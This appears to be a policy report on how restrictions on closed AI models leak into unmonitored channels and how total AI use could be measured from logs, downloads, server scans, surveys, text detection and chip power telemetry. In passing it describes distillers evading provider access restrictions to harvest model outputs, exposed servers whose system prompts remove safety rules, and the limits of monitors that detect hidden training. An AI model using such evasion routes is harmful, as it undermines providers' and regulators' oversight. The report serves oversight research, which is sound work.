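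Developers can also make each answer less useful to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that collect it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers who try to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Outsiders have not confirmed either figure, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Researchers have already trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

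Hiding a model's reasoning does less to protect its work as an agent. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see each action. A rival can record those actions, check whether the resulting code works, and train on the successful examples. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers have copied more in this area than in any other. It may also be the most dangerous area, because a model that codes well can write code for cyberattacks and help build its successor.

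Resellers in China offer access to Claude through computers in other countries, and some sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Delaying a model's release prevents this resale as long as nobody outside the company can use the model. But many delays are only partial. If a model goes first to a few hundred trusted businesses, resellers can try to get an account through any of them.

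A delay by one company may also achieve little if its competitors keep releasing models, because Chinese developers can learn from those. Even with nobody to learn from, Chinese developers would make some progress. ChinaTalk doubts that they make better use of limited computing power than American companies do, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and good ideas spread in both directions. If ChinaTalk is wrong, any delay would slow Chinese developers less.

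The autumn of 2026 offers a first, rough test. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and by late November Tom's Hardware expected the gap to widen, as it would under negative leakage. But the US government also tightened its rules on renting out chips in the same period, and Z.ai postponed releases because it had fewer chips, according to Reuters. Either change alone could have widened the gap. A better test would compare how long open models take to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, with how long they take to match GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold widely from the same month. Researchers would have to use tasks on which the two models did about equally well, since more advanced abilities take longer to match anyway.

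How soon open-weight models catch up affects how much American companies can slow down. In an essay that Qian quotes, Amodei argues that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. That treats the lead as a fixed amount of time, which every month of delay uses up. If Chinese developers slowed down too, the same lead would allow a longer pause. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

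### The Open-Weight Paradox

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open-weight models pushes demand into unmonitored channels unless governments also offer a governed alternative. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, an organisation that cannot download a model has to send its data to a foreign company or find an unofficial source.

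Its leading example is DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company built despite American export controls on chips. R1 shows that restricting chips is not enough. But according to Just Security, OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek's staff had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. If so, R1 also depended on access to closed models, and limiting that access might have delayed it. Z.ai's postponed releases suggest that chip controls can slow a developer even if they don't stop it.

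The two arguments are mostly about different limits. When an American company delays a closed model, existing open-weight models remain available, so a university in a country without suitable data centres can carry on as before. A ban on downloading open weights would affect that university directly, while people who had saved copies could keep using them unmonitored. The case for negative leakage does not support such a ban.

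They conflict over measures against distillation. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so some people there buy access from resellers. Many of these customers are presumably ordinary programmers who would otherwise have opened accounts in their own names. Instead, their requests reach Anthropic under false identities, and some of their sessions become training data for a competing model. Stricter identity checks would make distillation harder, but would probably also send more of these programmers to resellers or to Chinese models.

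A narrower restriction would push fewer people to unmonitored channels. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, proposes controlling specific dangerous abilities, such as reliably writing attacks that exploit serious software flaws, and leaving the rest of the model open. Developers might publish the main weights and reserve the most sensitive parts for people who prove their identity. De Gregorio admits that this would be technically difficult. Writing an attack also takes much the same skill as finding and fixing the flaw, so removing one ability might damage the other. Users with enough data and computing power could also try to train the missing ability back in.

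## Measuring total use from logs, downloads, scans and surveys

Even an exact figure for the open-weight lag would show only when people could switch to an open-weight model, not how many do. To learn whether a limit has reduced total use, researchers have to measure the channels it doesn't cover. If nothing else changed, they could then work out the leakage rate:

L = 1 − (fall in total use) / (fall in observed use)

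Nobody has a full count of AI use. Chips and electricity give an idea of how much AI people could run. The methods below are attempts to measure actual use, but they count conversations, tokens, downloads, servers, people or finished texts, and these units don't convert easily into one another.

### Provider usage studies

AI companies have the most detailed records, but only of their own customers. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day for the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. The samples came from its chat app, from Claude Code and Cowork (tools for longer tasks), and from API traffic that customers send directly to the company. Personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The API sample leaves out requests that reach Claude through another company's cloud, and none of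 the data covers other models.

Most of the published results are shares, which can stay the same while the total changes. Anthropic's index of use per person, for example, divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026) gives Uruguay a score of 1.89 and Australia, the leader, 6.40. If a new limit halved Claude use in every country, both scores would stay the same.

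Activity also moves between a company's own products. In the March edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) found that coding tasks were still moving from the chat app to automated work through the API. A study of the chat app alone would have shown coding's share falling, even if Claude was writing more code overall.

OpenAI's data have a similar gap. *Signals individual data* (2026) samples messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans only. It excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The share of work-related messages on these plans fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), but many people who had used their own accounts for work persuaded their employers to buy business accounts.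 If users send 1,000 work messages and 1,000 personal ones, and 400 of the work messages then move to business accounts, the measured work share falls from 50% to 37.5%, although people are doing as much work with ChatGPT as before.

The maps in these data can also mislead. OpenAI infers a user's location from the internet address of each request, and notes that this may be wrong for people who use a VPN. During a national ban like Italy's, someone who got back in through a French VPN server would be counted in France instead of Italy, so the data would overstate the fall in Italian use.

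Random samples also tend to miss rare misuse. If one conversation in ten million concerns a weapon, a sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. Providers find these cases by searching all their traffic for warning signs, which is why threat reports and usage studies describe such different users.

### Routing services

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens it passes to each model. People used these figures to argue that the Fable 5 suspension had driven developers to Chinese models. The data are unusual because they measure use of closed and open-weight models in the same unit. An opinion article in The Brussels Times (2026) reports that American models' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from around 70% to about 30% in a year.

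Use of American models appears to have grown even as their share fell. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) calculates that OpenRouter's monthly volume rose from about 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion eleven months later. At a 70% share, American models would have processed about 15 trillion tokens a month at the start, and at 30%, about 114 trillion at the end, an almost eightfold increase. The dates in the two articles don't match exactly, but a gap of a month or so would not turn that growth into a fall.

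The 30% also covers only traffic through OpenRouter, so it leaves out the usage that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a large cloud provider. OpenAI has never ranked first on OpenRouter, and JDN thinks this is because customers mostly use its models through its own API. In October 2025 Google said it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, about 60 times OpenRouter's total for September. OpenRouter's customers are probably also keener on cheap models than the average business, because a router is most useful to developers who compare prices and switch often.

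Measuring spending instead of tokens gives a different ranking. Anthropic handled 12% to 13% of OpenRouter's tokens in July 2026 but received more than half of the spending, according to OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026). Neither figure measures how many people used a model. Agents generate more than half of the platform's output tokens, Dataconomy reports, and one agent working overnight can use more tokens than a thousand people asking short questions. Free offers also increased the volume of at least one Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, although JDN puts free Chinese models at only about 10% of all traffic.

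Even within OpenRouter's own traffic, a country's share depends on which models are counted. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* gives a total of 172 trillion tokens for 5–11 October 2026, with 86.74 trillion (50%) for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion (11%) for American ones. The remaining 39% is assigned to neither country. Models from the rest of the world are unlikely to account for that much. More likely, the national totals include only the most popular models. They appear to do so in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), which reports 111.16 trillion Chinese tokens out of 210 trillion for the week to 22 November and compares the countries within the top nine models. If so, the 11% omits every American model lower down the list, and the true American share could easily be near 30%.

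Figures for earlier months conflict too. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* says that Chinese models had more than 30% of the traffic every week from 8 February 2026, while Global Times puts them at 6% to 13% in February. Both cite CNBC. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports a Chinese share of roughly 60% among US companies in July.

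OpenRouter's data is most useful for measuring leakage as an early sign that ordinary developers are changing models. People who want to hide their activity have little reason to send requests through a company that counts them.

### Downloads

Model-sharing sites publish download counts, which include models that people go on to run privately. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama and have been downloaded more than one billion times, more than any other open family.

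Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face generally counts a download when a program requests a particular file from the model's page, often a small configuration file, so the count includes automated tests and servers that fetch the model again each time they start. A company that restarts 50 servers every night could add 1,500 downloads a month without gaining any users. Another company that downloads the model once, copies it to all its offices and answers a million requests a day would add only one download.

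Users often compress a model to fit on a smaller computer, then upload the result under their own names. The original's download count doesn't include downloads of that version, or copies that people pass on through other sites or on a hard drive. A cumulative count also never falls, even if everyone who downloaded the model has deleted it.

Llama's popularity looks very different depending on how it is measured. Fortune reports that Llama handles less than 1% of the traffic through model routers, but a scan of servers across the internet found that it was the most common model family. Both findings can be true, because developers who pay by the token tend to use recent models, while someone with a home server may leave an old one running for years.

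Download counts can still help show when activity shifts. If a provider tightened its safeguards and downloads of models without refusals jumped the following week, while downloads of comparable ordinary models did not, that would suggest leakage. It would not show how much people used the models after downloading them.

### Internet scans

Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, conducted that scan to find computers running Ollama, a popular free program for using downloaded models. They found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*. More than half were on networks such as those of home internet providers. Most activity came from about 23,000 hosts that stayed online, while 36% appeared only once. Some of those may have been the same home computer under a new internet address, since many providers periodically change their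 customers' addresses.

The scan counts computers that answer requests from the public internet. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so the scan misses people who use it on a laptop without changing that setting. It also misses company servers behind a firewall, which blocks outside connections, and models that people run with other software. A scan can miss open servers too if it checks only Ollama's standard port, the numbered channel on which the program normally receives requests. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found in an earlier scan that more than a quarter of about 10,600 servers were not using that port.

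To estimate how many people run Ollama, researchers would need to know how often users leave it open to the internet. If one regular installation in 20 is exposed, the 23,000 persistent hosts would represent about 460,000 installations, and if it is one in 200, the total would be 4.6 million. A survey of Ollama users could narrow this range, although people who don't know their server is open would answer wrongly.

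The researchers could also read the system prompts (an owner's standing instructions to a model) of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, according to a Reuters article carried by Newsmax. They judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, including hacking, fraud and in some cases child sexual abuse material.

The 7.5% applies only to the quarter of models whose prompts were readable. That is about 1.9% of all the models, and the share among the other three quarters is unknown. A suspicious prompt doesn't show whether, or how often, anyone has used the model for harm. Harmful use is also possible without one, because a user can type a dangerous request into a model that has no special instructions. SentinelOne found 201 hosts whose prompts explicitly removed safety rules, and calls this a minimum. The count could miss models retrained to comply, since they wouldn't need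 such a prompt.

The exposed servers mostly run fairly small models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the copies use strong compression, which lets a model fit on cheaper hardware. These models can write phishing emails but are unlikely to carry out a long intrusion as well as a frontier model could. The groups most able to run a large open-weight model also seem likely to secure their servers, so the scan probably misses much of the use that matters most.

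The person misusing an open server may not be its owner. Anyone who finds one can send it requests for free, while the owner pays for the electricity. Researchers could measure this kind of misuse by setting up decoy servers and recording what strangers ask for. This would count requests instead of machines, but only requests from people who use other people's servers.

### Surveys

Surveys can reach people whose AI use leaves no public trace. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In late 2025, about 10% said they used it to produce goods or services. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to roughly 18%. Most of the increase came from the new wording, so comparing the two figures greatly overstates how many firms had just started using AI.

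The survey counts a firm with one occasional user the same as a firm where everyone uses AI all day. It doesn't measure how many requests a firm sends or show whether the models it uses are open-weight. The person who fills in the form may not know what colleagues do. When Bick, Blandin and Deming asked American workers directly in August 2025, about 37% said they used generative AI for their jobs. Part of the gap between the firm and worker figures arises because large firms employ many people but count only once each. Some of it probably comes from employees who haven't told their employer they use AI, as in the Gartner survey of cybersecurity leaders.

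People under-report use that could get them into trouble. An established remedy is to have each respondent privately toss a coin, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell why a particular person said yes. If 60% say yes, the coin accounts for 50 points and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is 20%. Because half of the answers carry no information, the margin of error with 1,000 respondents is about 6 points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question. The method would work for staff who break an employer's AI policy, but not for a criminal group that would never answer a survey.

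Providers also survey their own customers. About 9,700 people took part in the survey that Anthropic linked to its June usage data, and the company says they don't represent the general population. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out people with fewer than five recent sessions, so anyone who had given up Claude for an open-weight model would have been among the least likely to appear.

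A survey about important tasks would be a poor guide to the volume of AI use, because researchers can use AI most for tasks that aren't the most important. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions. People were analysing data in 33.7% of the sessions with Claude and 48.1% of those with Claude Code. But scientists in the accompanying survey ranked generating ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results.

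### AI-written text and code

Another approach is to estimate how much of the text people publish comes from AI. The estimate doesn't depend on the channel, since a press release can carry traces of AI whether its author used ChatGPT, a company's private system or a downloaded model.

Researchers treat a collection of texts as a mixture. If a fraction α of the texts are AI-written, the frequency of a word in the whole collection should be

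observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

Solving for α gives

α = (observed − human) / (AI − human)

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human texts and 11% of AI-written ones, and researchers find it in 3% of new texts. Then α, the share of new texts written by AI, is (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20%. Researchers actually combine many words and choose the value of α that best fits them all. They get the human frequencies from texts written before ChatGPT and the AI frequencies by having a model write similar texts. The method works better for a large collection than for a single document, because one person may like an unusual word.

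Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, which covers texts from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimate that by late 2024, AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial companies, up to 24% of corporate press releases and 14% of United Nations press releases. The estimated shares rose rapidly after ChatGPT appeared and then levelled off. The researchers could not tell whether people had stopped taking up AI or text from newer models had become harder to recognise.

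The estimate depends heavily on both comparison frequencies. In the example, if a newer model used the word in only 6% of its texts, the same data would imply an α of 40%. If people had picked up the word from AI-written text, so that it now appeared in 2% of human texts, α would be only 11%. Users can also ask the model for a plainer style or edit out telltale words. The method also may not reliably distinguish AI-written text from human writing that AI corrected.

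In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for words that became much more common in biomedical abstracts than earlier trends would predict. This method didn't require generating AI texts for comparison. They concluded that people had used AI on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The figure is a minimum because an author can use AI without any of these words ending up in the abstract.

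AI-written code also has a recognisable style. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to tell AI-written Python functions from human ones and applied it to code on GitHub. It estimates that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions American developers published there around the end of 2024. A similar classifier might show whether the developers who stopped crediting Claude in Hua's study of the Fable 5 suspension were still using AI.

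All three datasets end around 2024, and AI writing has changed a great deal since then. Anyone repeating the work now would need new samples from current models, including open-weight ones, because a detector trained only on ChatGPT text might miss text from Qwen.

If those problems were solved, the method could give a leakage rate, L, for ordinary writing. Suppose AI had helped with 20% of press releases before a limit and 18% afterwards, while the provider's records implied that its own contribution fell by 5 percentage points. Total use fell by only 2 points, so 3 of the 5 points moved elsewhere and L is 0.6. But if the estimate of the total change were off by one point either way, L could be between 0.4 and 0.8. The same error would make it impossible to assess limits that reduce the provider's contribution only slightly.

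Published text also reveals little about serious misuse. Researchers could look for AI-written propaganda or phishing emails, but a person who asks a model how to make a weapon doesn't normally publish the answer.

### Proxy signals for open-weight models

The November 2026 framework for open-weight models from Tse and colleagues suggests several indirect signs of how people use a model after its release. Its first suggestion is to study abuse of similar closed models, on the assumption that people misuse downloaded ones in similar ways. This can reveal kinds of misuse to look for, but it's much less reliable for estimating how common they are, because people who leave a monitored model may differ from those who stay. If a closed provider drives away everyone who asks about malware, malware will look like a minor problem in its traffic even as more people turn to downloaded models for it.

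Developers can also monitor modified versions posted on public sites. Researchers have methods for inferring which original model a modified one comes from, and others propose mapping whole repositories to show how models are related. Such monitoring can show how many modified versions are public and what their makers changed, but not who runs them. Restrictions on use don't reliably carry over to modified versions, so a licence that bans weapons work may be missing from the uploaded copy.

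Watermarks offer more direct evidence of use. A watermark in a model's weights can identify a copy even after the model has been modified, and a watermark in its output can show which model produced a text. If an open-weight model watermarked its output and most users left the marks in place, researchers could search public text for them without relying on word frequencies. Determined users can remove both kinds of watermark, so the count would be most complete for people who have no reason to hide their use.

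The framework also recommends that developers, hosting firms and others share early warnings and incident reports. Tse and colleagues state that none of these methods closes the visibility gap.

### Estimating an unseen population from overlapping lists

If two organisations share incomplete lists of the same population, they can also use the number of names on both to estimate how many people are on neither. Biologists developed this method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If few fish in the second catch are marked, the lake must hold many.

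As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI provider has identified 400 actors who use AI for cybercrime, and a security company has identified 300 from servers and forums connected with open-weight models. When they compare records, they find 60 actors on both lists. The security company has therefore found 60 of the provider's 400, or 15%. If it finds the same share of all actors, its 300 are 15% of the total, and the total must be 2,000. In general,

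N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of actors on both, and N is the estimated total. The two organisations know of 640 different actors between them (400 + 300 − 60), so another 1,360 would be unknown to both. Chance alone gives the estimate a margin of error of about 420 either way.

The formula assumes that being on one list makes an actor neither more nor less likely to be on the other. That is doubtful when people use one channel instead of the other. Someone who switches completely to open-weight models may never appear in the provider's records, and someone who is happy with a closed model has no reason to set up a server. If so, fewer actors than expected will be on both lists, and the estimate will be too high. The table shows four populations that would produce the same two lists.

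| Situation | True number of actors | Expected on both lists by chance | Found on both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 2,000 | 60 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Actors on one list tend to avoid the other channel | 1,000 | 120 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Careless actors tend to be on both lists | 3,000 | 40 | 60 | 2,000 |
| A third of the matches go unrecognised | 1,333 | 90 | 60 | 2,000 |

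In the second row, avoidance halves the overlap and so doubles the estimate. In the third row, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low, which may happen because active, careless criminals are easy for everyone to find. The two effects could partly cancel out, but nobody could tell from the two lists alone.

Matching people across lists is also difficult because people who misuse AI rarely give their real names. A company that counted accounts would list the man in Bangladesh with 29 Claude accounts 29 times instead of once. If he used different names elsewhere, the organisations might not recognise him on each other's lists. The population also has to stay roughly the same while the organisations collect their lists. A provider's list from January and a forum list from December could have few names in common just because many actors started or stopped during the year.

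Researchers have used the method to estimate the size of other hidden groups. Silverman compared several overlapping lists to estimate that the United Kingdom had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013, when the authorities knew of fewer than 3,000. With more than two lists, researchers can check whether some pairs overlap more or less than expected and adjust for it, but they still have to make an assumption about the people who appear on no list.

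AI companies would have to share enough information about the actors they ban for someone to match them across lists. They already share such information in individual cases, such as OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan influence operation. A trusted outside body could compare coded identifiers, such as payment details and internet addresses, without giving either company the other's full list. With lists from two closed providers and one source of open-weight activity, it could also test for avoidance directly. If people banned by one provider turned up among the other's users much more often than among open-weight users, that would suggest they mostly move between closed models, where a provider can still see them.

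## Measuring total use from chips, power and audits

Every request to an AI model takes computation, even if nobody outside the company learns of it. Researchers can therefore estimate how much computation a company's chips perform and subtract the amount needed for its reported customer use. The remainder, or *residual*, consists of training, experiments and the company's internal use.

### A worked residual

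Take a company with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 30% of that speed (their *utilisation*). In a day of 86,400 seconds they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 operations

A model needs about two operations per token for each active parameter (a parameter it uses for that token). With 100 billion active parameters, it needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the day's computation could process about 13 trillion tokens. If customers account for 4 trillion, the residual is 9 trillion token-equivalents.

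Training uses up these equivalents faster than answering requests does because it adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much computation as processing it for a customer, so the 9 trillion would cover only 3 trillion tokens of training.

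The residual is very sensitive to utilisation, especially if customers use most of the chips' output. The table gives daily figures in trillions of tokens.

| Utilisation | Total | Residual if customers use 4 trillion | Residual if customers use 8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 13.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 17.3 | 13.3 | 9.3 |

The calculation also assumes that all work runs at the same utilisation, but generating text for customers often uses a chip less fully than training does. If generation ran at 10% utilisation, the 4 trillion customer tokens would occupy about 93,000 of the 100,000 chips instead of 31,000. The remaining chips, at 30%, could do only about 1 trillion token-equivalents of work.

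The formula also assumes that everyone uses the same model. If customers mostly use a small model with 20 billion active parameters, their 4 trillion tokens take as much computation as 0.8 trillion from the large model, and the residual rises to 12.2 trillion. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed for long documents and the computation a provider saves by storing parts of prompts it has already processed.

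Some of these errors cancel out when researchers compare the same company at two dates, but the comparison can show leakage that didn't happen. Suppose a limit cuts customer use from 4 trillion tokens a day to 3 trillion. If researchers assume the same utilisation at both dates, the residual rises by 1 trillion, an apparent leakage rate of 100%, even if the company left the spare chips idle and no use shifted to unmonitored channels. Researchers need a separate measure of how busy the chips were, such as the site's electricity use, before they can call the rise leakage.

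### Chips, power and spending

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of who uses AI chips. It measures the chips in H100-equivalents. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The chip in the worked example is about half as fast, which is close to an H100's speed at 16-bit precision. Assuming the wrong precision can therefore make an estimate wrong by a factor of two, apart from any error in utilisation.

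Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. They cover research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
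| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI bases its estimate of OpenAI's chips on the company's statement that its electrical capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It converts capacity into chips by assuming that OpenAI's new capacity used the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by the likely rental price of a chip. This gives 1.64 million chips for the end of 2025, which is close to the power-based estimate, but 506,000 for the end of 2024, which is about a third higher.

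Anthropic's figure is less certain because it relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

Estimating the number of servers from power readings can also go wrong if the analyst relies on manufacturers' ratings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a server rated at 10.2 kilowatts peaked at 8.4. If 10,000 such servers drew 84 megawatts, dividing by the rating would give a count of only about 8,200.

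Estimating tokens from chips introduces a much larger error. At 30% utilisation, OpenAI's chips could process about 450 trillion tokens a day with the model in the worked example. Google's October 2025 token count was only about 43 trillion a day, although its AI lab had similar computing power. Internal work could explain part of this tenfold gap, but probably not most of it. More likely, serving customers uses far less than 30% of the chips' peak speed. An outsider who subtracted reported tokens from such an estimate could mistake the error for heavy internal use.

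The conversion from chips to tokens also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A researcher who used last year's figure for tokens per chip would underestimate this year's total by more than 40%.

Spending gives a more reliable split, because it compares the cost of chips for customers with the cost of chips for research. OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about equally between research and development and serving customers. For Anthropic, Epoch AI calculates from press reports that computing cost $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for customers, which puts research at about 60% of the total. The customer figure comes from a reported profit margin, and the underlying numbers were projections from December 2025.

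These divisions don't measure how much AI a company's staff use for their own work. Research and development includes failed experiments, small test models and final training runs. Epoch AI finds that final runs were a small share of research and development costs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. It also warns that research may use chips less fully than final training does, so equal spending doesn't necessarily mean equal computation.

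Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation took three months, and 12 million if it took six. The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million. The rest includes chips running open-weight models in data centres, but also chips used for smaller developers' work, scientific models and social media recommendation systems. The remainder is therefore only a very loose upper limit on open-weight use in data centres.

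All these figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

### Records that could divide the residual

Cloud companies already hold some of the missing information. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. To bill a customer, a cloud company has to know how much capacity the customer reserved and for how long, but it doesn't necessarily know whether the customer used the chips to run a chatbot or to train a new model.

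Records of individual jobs would show more, and at least one developer has collected them on a large scale. Vercellino and colleagues describe a dataset from the Shanghai AI Lab that covers 880,000 jobs over six months of 2023, including training, fine-tuning and answering requests. The idea that cloud companies should keep and check such records for a regulator is still only a proposal. The regulator would need records from every cloud company that a developer uses, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider that could supply them.

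A chip registry would list who owns each advanced chip and where it is. This would improve the chip count, the first number in the calculation, but would not show what the chips do. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a partial substitute built from satellite images and building permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites in September 2026. A full registry is still a proposal, and it would miss smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, as many as the company in the worked example has.

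Power meters and sensors could show what kind of work the chips do, and three studies from 2026 have tested this. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter for a whole data centre. Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors that Nvidia builds into its chips. The table gives the results for operators who don't try to hide anything.

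| Study | What the detector reads | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Power, temperature, memory use and other built-in readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the chip's power cables, 10 million times a second | 930 recordings from one H200 chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, answering requests and non-AI work |
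| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of the whole site, at least twice a second | Simulation only | Detects at least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms |

Training stands out in a whole site's power use because thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. But other work with a similar rhythm can set off a detector that looks for this pattern, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on measurements from a real data centre.

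Kimpson and colleagues apply a false-alarm rate of 1% to five-minute windows. There are 288 such windows in a day, so a site that never ran a large training job would still produce about three alarms a day. An inspector would need to look for a pattern over many windows before accusing anyone.

These detectors could divide the residual into training and internal use of finished models. In the worked example, if they showed that training took half of the 13 trillion token-equivalents, answering requests would account for the other 6.5 trillion. Customers use 4 trillion, so the remaining 2.5 trillion would be internal use. The detectors can't measure internal use on their own, because a chip draws about the same power whether it writes code for a customer or for an employee. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from answering requests, because a model generates many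 answers during training.

Chips already contain sensors, and reading them doesn't slow the work. But the operator's software normally reports the readings, so a regulator has to trust the operator. Preventing the operator from changing or replacing the reports would require secure hardware. IFP, the think tank cited earlier on distillation, notes that Nvidia already sells a system for protecting computations on its chips, but wants more robust versions to verify how companies use the chips. IFP also describes spot checks, in which an outside system would repeat a small sample of a company's jobs and compare the results with the company's reports.

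None of this technology is mature, and IFP thinks barely 50 people in the world work on it. IFP proposes a consortium of companies and CAISI to develop prototypes, run prize competitions and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders can verify. A suitable test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is less than Anthropic spends on computing in a day at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

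On-site inspection is well established in other industries. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. In a data centre, inspectors could count chips and check that nobody had tampered with the meters. But a short visit would be a poor guide to how a company divides its computing between training and serving customers. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest, so the division could vary with the time of day.

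For foreign data centres that are closed to inspectors, IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies use satellite images, heat sensors and supply-chain records. These methods may reveal a large undeclared site, but the agencies would probably keep many of their findings secret.

### Evaluators and auditors inside companies

An evaluator who works inside a company could skip most of these estimates by reading the records that show which chips each job was assigned. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators from outside organisations. How much these pledges help to measure total use depends on which records the evaluators can open and what they can publish.

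The nearest precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information about their internal use of AI. They also let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over it.

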